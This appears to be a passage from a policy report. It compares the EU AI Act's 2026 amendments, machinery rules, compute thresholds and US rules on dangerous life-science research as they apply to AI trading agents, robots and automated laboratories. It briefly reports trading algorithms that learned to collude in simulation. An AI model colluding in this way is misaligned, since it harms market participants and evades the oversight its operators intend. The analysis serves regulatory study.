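Providers can partly influence the result, because the first test depends on the purpose they state. But the European Commission warns in the same draft that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's marketing promotes them. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), two lawyers, advise machine makers to settle borderline cases early, such as whether a function only assists the operator or controls something critical to safety.

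The Act makes most of the safety norms that AI companies follow voluntarily into legal duties for providers of high-risk systems. A provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, document how the system works, and design it so that people can oversee it. The provider must also report serious incidents, which are events that lead to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. Providers need not report near misses, because they lead to none of these outcomes.

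### What the 2026 amendments changed

The high-risk duties do not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties for the uses in Annex III moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Legislators said the main reasons were that technical standards were late and national authorities were behind in their preparations.

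The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025. Since 2 December 2026, they have also covered AI that produces child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The Act is expected to take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk model before the relevant date can also keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. This rule is simple to apply to a lift, but much less clear for a robot whose software the maker retrains every month, because retraining can change what the robot does while the design on paper stays the same.

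The amendments also clarified the term "safety component". AI qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose. Otherwise, AI used only for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency or automation does not qualify.

The omnibus amendment's largest change for robotics was to move machinery to a part of the AI Act where only a few provisions apply directly, as was already the case for aircraft. Before the amendment, a high-risk AI system in a machine would have had to meet the requirements of both the Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation. The Commission must now add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must cover the design of the AI itself, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting.

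*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* says the protection was moved, not dropped, and EUROGIP, in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), expects the Machinery Regulation to become the main framework for AI with a safety function in machines. Both are right about the legal plan, but nobody can judge whether the protection is equivalent until the Commission has written the requirements.

### Five systems through the filters

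The table gives the likely result for five systems of the kinds described in earlier sections.

| System | Is it AI under the Act? | Does a research exemption apply? | Is it high-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary algorithm that designs an antenna | Disputed | Only if the work is purely scientific or before release | No |
| Order router with fixed rules | Probably not | No | No |
| Trading agent that learns | Yes | Not once it trades live | No |
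| University self-driving laboratory | Probably | Probably | Probably not |
| Factory humanoid with learned control | Yes | Not once it is on sale | Disputed |

The guidelines support both answers to whether the algorithm that designed the antenna is AI. The omnibus slightly strengthens the case that it is. A new annex, which sorts AI systems into types for the bodies that certify them, includes "AI systems based on search and optimisation". Legislators therefore regard some such systems as AI, but the annex does not show which ones. The answer has little practical effect here, because designing antennas is not a listed use and the algorithm is not part of the finished antenna. Even if it were, an outside assessment required only because of radio interference would not make it high-risk under the omnibus.

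The order router is the clearest exclusion, since the Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. In *AI Governance in Algorithmic Trading*, Azzutti (2024) nevertheless counts rule-based order routing as the first of three generations of AI in finance. His scheme is a history of the technology, not a legal test, but it shows how easily a specialist's idea of AI can differ from the Act's.

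A trading system that learns is certainly AI, yet the Act imposes almost no duties on its owner. The owner must take measures to support the AI literacy of its staff, as must every provider and professional user of AI. Azzutti regrets this gap. He finds the Act's requirements for high-risk systems more detailed than those in EU trading law, which treats simple and complex algorithms alike, and he proposes that trading law grade algorithms by risk, as the Act does. Better documentation could help an investigator understand a manipulation that an agent had learned. But the Act contains no equivalent of the automatic order limits in RTS 6, so it would be a poor replacement for the trading rules.

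A laboratory that sells experiments to companies may lose the Act's exemption for scientific research. Even then, it would be high-risk only if its AI were a safety component of a product that needed outside assessment. The developer of the language model the laboratory uses may have separate obligations.

The humanoid robot is the hardest to classify. A fault in its learned controller could injure someone, so the controller is probably a safety component. But the robot is high-risk only if the Machinery Regulation also requires an outside body to assess it.

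### Three other ways to draw the line

Some laws use a different trigger (the fact about a system that makes the law apply to it). The next table shows which of the five systems each of three such triggers would cover.

| System | Learned safety function in a machine | Automated trading or driving | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antenna designer | No | No | No |
| Fixed-rule router | No | Yes | No |
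| Learning trader | No | Yes | No |
| University laboratory | Possibly | No | Only a large language model it uses |
| Factory humanoid | Disputed | No | Probably not |

The Machinery Regulation will replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an outside assessment for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and for such systems built into a machine. In both cases, the requirement applies only if the system performs a safety function. For example, a neural network might detect people and stop a robot arm.

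If a humanoid has a conventional safety channel and its learned model only decides how to pick up boxes, neither category seems to apply. If the learned model also has to keep the robot upright during an emergency stop, it performs a safety function, and the robot would probably need the outside assessment. The term "self-evolving" plainly covers a model that keeps learning while in use, but a manufacturer could argue that a model fixed before sale no longer evolves.

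This trigger does not cover harm from learned behaviour outside the safety function, such as a robot pouring water over a power outlet. It also does not cover some laboratory equipment, because the regulation excludes machinery built specially for research and meant for temporary use in laboratories. Manufacturers can most easily avoid the trigger by leaving safety to a conventional channel. This is often the safer design for a fixed robot arm, so avoiding the trigger does little harm in that case. Avoiding it by claiming that a fixed model is not self-evolving would be worse, because the model could make the same mistakes without the outside check.

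The rules for algorithmic trading and the US crash reporting order apply to automated functions regardless of the technique they use, so they cover old code like Knight Capital's as well as neural networks. Their weakness is that each covers only one activity. The crash order does not cover a humanoid robot that falls on a warehouse worker, and legislators have to notice each new activity before they can write rules for it.

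To avoid this kind of trigger, a company usually has to change what its system does. A trading firm could have people enter its software's suggested trades by hand, but the delay would lose much of the advantage of automation. The levels of driving automation give companies more discretion. A carmaker that describes its system as Level 2 has fewer crashes to report than one that claims Level 3.

California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold by computing power, at 10²⁶ training operations. The AI Act similarly presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Such a threshold suits models with so many possible uses that no list could cover them. Developers can also estimate the number of operations before training starts, which is much easier than predicting what the model will be able to do.

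The protein design models described earlier fall short of these thresholds, and the trading algorithms that learned to collude in simulation came nowhere near them. Their longest training session lasted 50 billion periods, so if each of the two traders needed a generous 1,000 operations per period, the total was:

50 billion × 2 × 1,000 = 10¹⁴ operations

This is a trillionth of California's threshold. A threshold low enough to include these traders would also cover a great deal of ordinary software. Developers of large models can stay below the threshold by training more efficiently, which they already have strong commercial reasons to do. A model just below the threshold could then be as capable as an older one above it.

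### The case for a narrow definition

If the Act covered every program that searches for a good answer, it would include route planners and spreadsheet optimisation tools, for which many of its duties would make little sense. The data rules, for instance, are largely meant to prevent discrimination, which is hardly a concern when an algorithm designs an antenna. The Act partly reflects this, since its data rules apply only to test data when a high-risk system has not been trained on data. When legislators wrote the omnibus, they also found that the Act was costing companies more than expected and that the old definition of a safety component risked making too many systems high-risk.

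There is a similar case for protecting research. If doctoral students had to prepare a full risk file for each harmless evolutionary experiment, they would run fewer of them, and universities would find the paperwork harder to handle than large companies would.

These are good reasons to limit the duties but weaker ones to narrow the definition of AI. The list of high-risk uses already excludes most software. The Commission expects "the vast majority" of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act, so counting evolutionary algorithms as AI would add little beyond the mild duty on staff AI literacy. Excluding systems by technique can also subject two lenders to different rules for the same decision. Trading law avoids this by covering every technique and limiting the activity instead.

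The research exemption leaves a larger gap than the definition does. A trading firm or robot maker outside the AI Act still has to follow detailed rules written for its industry. A self-driving laboratory is subject to general safety law, but nothing in the Act requires anyone to test the software that picks its experiments. Legislators could keep the exemption for most research and remove it when software can start hazardous experiments without a person's approval. The Act would then cover the few laboratories where a wrong choice could injure someone, without covering the antenna designer.

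## Safety conditions set by research funders, journals and conferences

Funders, journals and conferences can set safety conditions where product law does not, because even a laboratory exempt from the EU's AI Act needs money, and its researchers usually want to publish. The most developed example is US oversight of dangerous life-science research, which works mainly through federal grants. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties governs laboratory biosafety. The select agent rules are a partial exception, but they cover only listed pathogens and toxins.

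### How the 2024 policy worked

In May 2024 the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* merged three older policies and sorted risky experiments into two categories.

An experiment belonged to Category 1 if it used a listed pathogen or toxin, if experts could reasonably expect one of nine outcomes (such as greater virulence or resistance to treatment), and if someone could use the results, with little or no modification, to cause serious harm. The list included every select agent and most other pathogens that need high containment, but it left out some familiar ones, such as HIV and the tuberculosis bacterium.

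Category 2 covered experiments likely to make a potential pandemic pathogen spread more easily among people, cause worse disease or evade immunity. It also covered work that recreated an extinct pathogen of this kind. In both categories, an outcome counted if specialists would give it a "non-trivial likelihood", so a possible but very improbable result did not trigger a review.

For example, a university virologist who wanted a federal grant to study whether bird flu could adapt to spread between people first had to assess the project herself and tell the funding agency that it might belong to Category 2. If the agency liked the science, a committee at her university checked her assessment, weighed the risks against the benefits and drafted a plan to reduce the risks. A panel convened by the agency's parent department then reviewed all of this, ideally within 90 days. (For Category 1, the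 agency decided without the department.) She could start only after the agency had approved the plan and decided that the benefits justified the risks.

If a researcher or institution broke these rules, the agency could suspend or end the grant and refuse to fund the institution's other life-science research. This gave universities a reason to supervise their professors that the protein designers' voluntary commitments do not provide.

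The policy was much less strict about computational work. It encouraged institutions to review models, including AI models, that could directly enable someone to design an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a new toxin. The review was supposed to consider whether to do the research and how to share the results, but an institution that skipped it faced no penalty.

### The 2025 order and the 2026 ban

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). It gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, but the replacement took 441 days. The order also directed agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a pathogen or toxin more harmful in specified ways.

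*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) drops the list of pathogens. It bans federal funding for research on any biological agent if the research has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. Under the old policy, officials could approve a dangerous experiment if its benefits justified the risks. Now a single independent board reviews borderline projects to make sure they fall outside the ban. A project's possible contribution to vaccines and treatments still counts in its favour, but the bird flu study would probably get no federal money.

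Enforcement is stricter too. Researchers must state in writing whether their project might be covered, and a violation can make them and their institution ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. The order also makes compliance "material" to the government's payments. That term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from those who obtain money dishonestly.

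The board may audit up to 25% of the statements that a project is not covered. The disclosure model used earlier for crash reports gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose a researcher would lose a $1 million grant by declaring a project, and another $5 million if officials caught her hiding it. Hiding it is the worse choice only if the chance of detection is above 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%. Auditing a quarter of statements would be enough if the auditors always recognised a covered project, but auditing a tenth would not. Funding agencies also check the statements for proposals under consideration, which raises the chance of detection. None of this helps when a researcher honestly misjudges her own project.

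As of late 2026, the ban on high-risk life sciences research exists, but the system for reviewing borderline projects is unfinished. A notice from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, keeps flagged projects paused until the agency sets its own requirements (*USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, and another gives them 180. The earlier deadline passed on 17 November, and a week later Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still told researchers to watch for guidance. By comparison, NIH published its guidance on the new DNA screening policy eight days after that policy came out.

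### Too broad and too vague?

The Chinese magazine 科技导报 (2026) reports that officials suspended 40 projects in 2025 and that about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The 2024 policy had deliberately left the tuberculosis bacterium off its Category 1 list. A list can omit a new pathogen, including one designed by a model, but using a definition without a list can stop work that few specialists consider a pandemic risk.

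Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford University epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control of such research, told the magazine's source that the policy could prove too lax or too strict. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that other supporters of regulation also worry about its vague wording. Infectious-disease specialists quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) object more fundamentally that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for an outbreak. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* made a similar point about the original order, but welcomed the attempt to prevent misuse.

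These critics have a good case on tuberculosis. The wider claim about preparedness is harder to judge, because it depends on what the banned experiments would have shown and on how often the board allows borderline work.

### Computational designs and private money

The 2026 policy does not ban purely computational research, even when used to design a new biological agent, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concerns. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Nextgov notes that the policy mentions the risks of AI but does not prohibit its use in hazardous projects. A group of agencies will monitor developments.

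Drawing the line at physical work is reasonable when a person plans the experiments in advance. In an automated laboratory, an AI agent may write a new plan halfway through. The policy then relies on the lead researcher to notice that the work has become dangerous, stop it at once and notify the agency within 24 hours. At the pace of AutoDNA's message experiment, the hardware would carry out about 1,350 operations a day, so a researcher who checked the results each morning could notice the danger too late.

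Who pays for an experiment matters even more than whether it is physical. The table compares the two policies.

| Who does the work and who pays | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| University, federal grant | Approval needed before the risky experiments start | Banned, or reviewed by the board if borderline |
| University with federal grants, private money for this project | University assesses the risks and follows a plan, where the agency has power to require it | University must identify the work and report it yearly, and is encouraged to prevent it |
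| Company with no federal life-science money | Encouraged to set up similar oversight | Encouraged to do so, or risk losing eligibility for later grants and contracts |

The newer policy is in one respect weaker than the older one for privately funded projects at a university. It requires the university to report an experiment that the government considers too dangerous to fund, but only encourages the university to assess the risks or stop the work. The select-agent rules still apply regardless of who funds the research.

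The 2025 order set a 180-day deadline for a strategy on research without federal funding and a proposal to fill any gaps in the law. More than a year later, the 2026 policy said that stopping all such research would require new legislation and that a working group would explore the options. A company that never wants federal money can therefore ignore the policy. This gap matters more for automated biology than for traditional virology because companies pay for much of the automation. OpenAI and Ginkgo, for example, funded their own experiments with GPT-5.

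### Could biosafety committees review automated laboratories?

Institutions that NIH supports need a biosafety committee if they work with modified or synthetic genetic material. The committee reviews the risks of that research, and since June 2025 NIH has expected institutions to publish the minutes of the committee's meetings.

These institutions also have unusually strong duties to report near misses. NIH's (2026) comparison of current and proposed rules shows that they must report significant accidents within 30 days. In high-containment laboratories, they must tell NIH immediately about even a potential exposure, whether or not anyone was infected. The public can request these reports under freedom-of-information law, whereas California exempts AI developers' incident reports from such requests.

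Fox and Martens (2026), in *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, argue that institutions can extend these committees to automated facilities rather than create new ones. For a cloud laboratory, they recommend the screening at submission and customer checks discussed earlier, and access that depends on risk. For a laboratory that picks its own experiments, part of the oversight would have to be built into the system, by limiting its goals, reagents and procedures and requiring a person's approval before any high-risk step. Their proposed performance targets include reviewing every submission that falls under the rules and keeping a complete record.

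A committee could have done this for the GPT-5 project, where the limits of the search seldom changed. It would be much harder with AutoDNA, which can explore a set of procedures in under 7 hours, so about 100 rounds could fit between monthly meetings. The committee would have to approve boundaries in advance and depend on software to enforce them. It would then need members who could judge whether the software does so, a skill biosafety committees have not traditionally needed.

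Fox and Martens make a plausible case, but they do not report a trial in which a committee reviewed an autonomous laboratory. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to extend the rules from genetic material to all biohazards, while reducing paperwork for low-risk research. A chemistry laboratory such as the A-Lab, whose hazards are heat, dust and reactive compounds, would still fall outside a committee's remit. When a university scientist sends an experiment to a company's cloud laboratory, the two institutions would also have to agree whose committee is responsible. Fox and Martens want identifiable investigators and committees to remain accountable, which would at least prevent each institution from assuming that the other had checked.

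### Conditions on public money for autonomous laboratories

The Genesis Mission, which the US government launched in November 2025, has put robotic laboratories at the centre of federal science strategy. The executive order that created it requires the programme's computing platform to meet security standards, including those for cybersecurity and supply chains. These standards protect the platform from spies and hackers but do not determine which experiments an AI agent may run. It is unclear whether grants under the programme carry separate conditions on which experiments are allowed.

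A biology laboratory with a federal life-science grant must comply with the 2026 policy whether people or software choose its experiments. No equivalent policy appears to cover a federally funded materials laboratory, although ordinary safety law still applies. In a roadmap sponsored by the Department of Energy, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report that combining capable models with remotely operated laboratories has raised dual-use concerns that existing policy does not address.

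A programme like Genesis would be a convenient place to start setting safety conditions, because the government is paying for the laboratories while they are being designed. The programme could require grant recipients to have independent temperature and pressure limits, record blocked commands, and report near misses. Adding these safeguards once the equipment was running would be much more expensive.

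### Impact statements and disclosure rules

Publication rules also apply to privately funded researchers who want to publish. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical issues and possible effects on society. A year later it replaced the statement with a checklist. One item asked whether the authors had discussed potential negative effects on society, and they could answer no if they justified that answer.

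Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues analysed a sample of the 2020 statements and found that authors discussed subjects such as bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, with varying detail and certainty. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all of that year's papers and concluded in 2022 that such a requirement needs better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion. Both groups studied what authors wrote, which cannot show whether anyone changed or abandoned a project because of the rule. A statement written just before a deadline comes too late to make an experiment safer, though it can still influence what the authors release.

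Evidence from journals is more discouraging. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues cite analyses which found that rules on disclosing AI use have done little to reduce undisclosed AI-assisted writing. This fits the disclosure model above, because an editor can seldom prove that an author used AI, and an author who admits it may worry about seeming less competent. Undisclosed writing help is not a laboratory hazard, so the finding is little direct evidence about safety rules, but it gives reason to doubt any rule that relies on authors to volunteer information nobody can check.

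Journals do better when they ask for evidence from a third party. Many already require proof that an ethics committee approved a study on people or animals, and they could also ask for proof of a biosafety committee's approval. The 2026 policy suggests that journals consider stricter review for papers that may describe dangerous research. Requiring biosafety approval could discourage researchers from skipping it, since they would know from the start that they could not publish without it. It would not affect companies that keep their results secret.

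### Objections to carrying rules from one field to another

General AI rules may not fit a field's hazards. California's computing threshold, for example, excludes every specialised protein design model with a published estimate of its training compute. The tuberculosis projects suggest that even a rule written specifically for biology can cover the wrong experiments.

Paperwork may also replace judgement. The 2026 policy requires every institution with any federal life-science funding to set up a review committee, appoint a contact person and train its researchers every year. Read literally, this includes a small college whose only grant is for studying pond snails. People who fill in forms about risks they do not have may stop reading them, and Knight Capital's chief executive signed an annual certificate without noticing what it said. Still, the 2024 policy shows that a form can prompt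 useful judgement when it sends a few risky projects to specialists and leaves the rest alone.

Engineers also object that outsiders overlook safeguards that already work. A factory robot's independent safety channel protects people better than most AI policies could. Users of AI agents have often adopted limits without being told to. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues cite a study of agents in everyday use, which found that most ran only a few steps before a person intervened. However, the teams in that study named reliability as their main obstacle. If they limit agents mainly because the agents make mistakes, they may relax those limits as the models improve, even where the remaining mistakes are dangerous.

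People often reply that a field's own professional bodies should help write its rules, and there is good evidence for this. Robot makers helped write a safety standard with specific formulas, and DNA suppliers were screening orders years before the government told their customers to use suppliers that screen. NIH's biosafety rules have lasted nearly 50 years, and the agency held six regional meetings and took comments from researchers, biosafety staff and the public before drafting their replacement.

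But a field's own bodies can write rules that require little of their members. Nobody enforces the protein designers' commitments, and NeurIPS dropped its impact statement after one year. People outside the profession may also have no say in the rules, just as the older people who would use home robots have had no say in the ISO standard. Professional bodies are therefore better placed to decide how to control a hazard than whether their members have done enough.

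Under NIH's draft, local committees would continue to review experiments, but each institution would have to describe its procedures, assure NIH in writing that it will comply, and renew NIH's approval every four years. At present, an institution only has to register its committee and update the membership annually. Public comments closed on 19 October 2026, and NIH has not yet adopted the draft.
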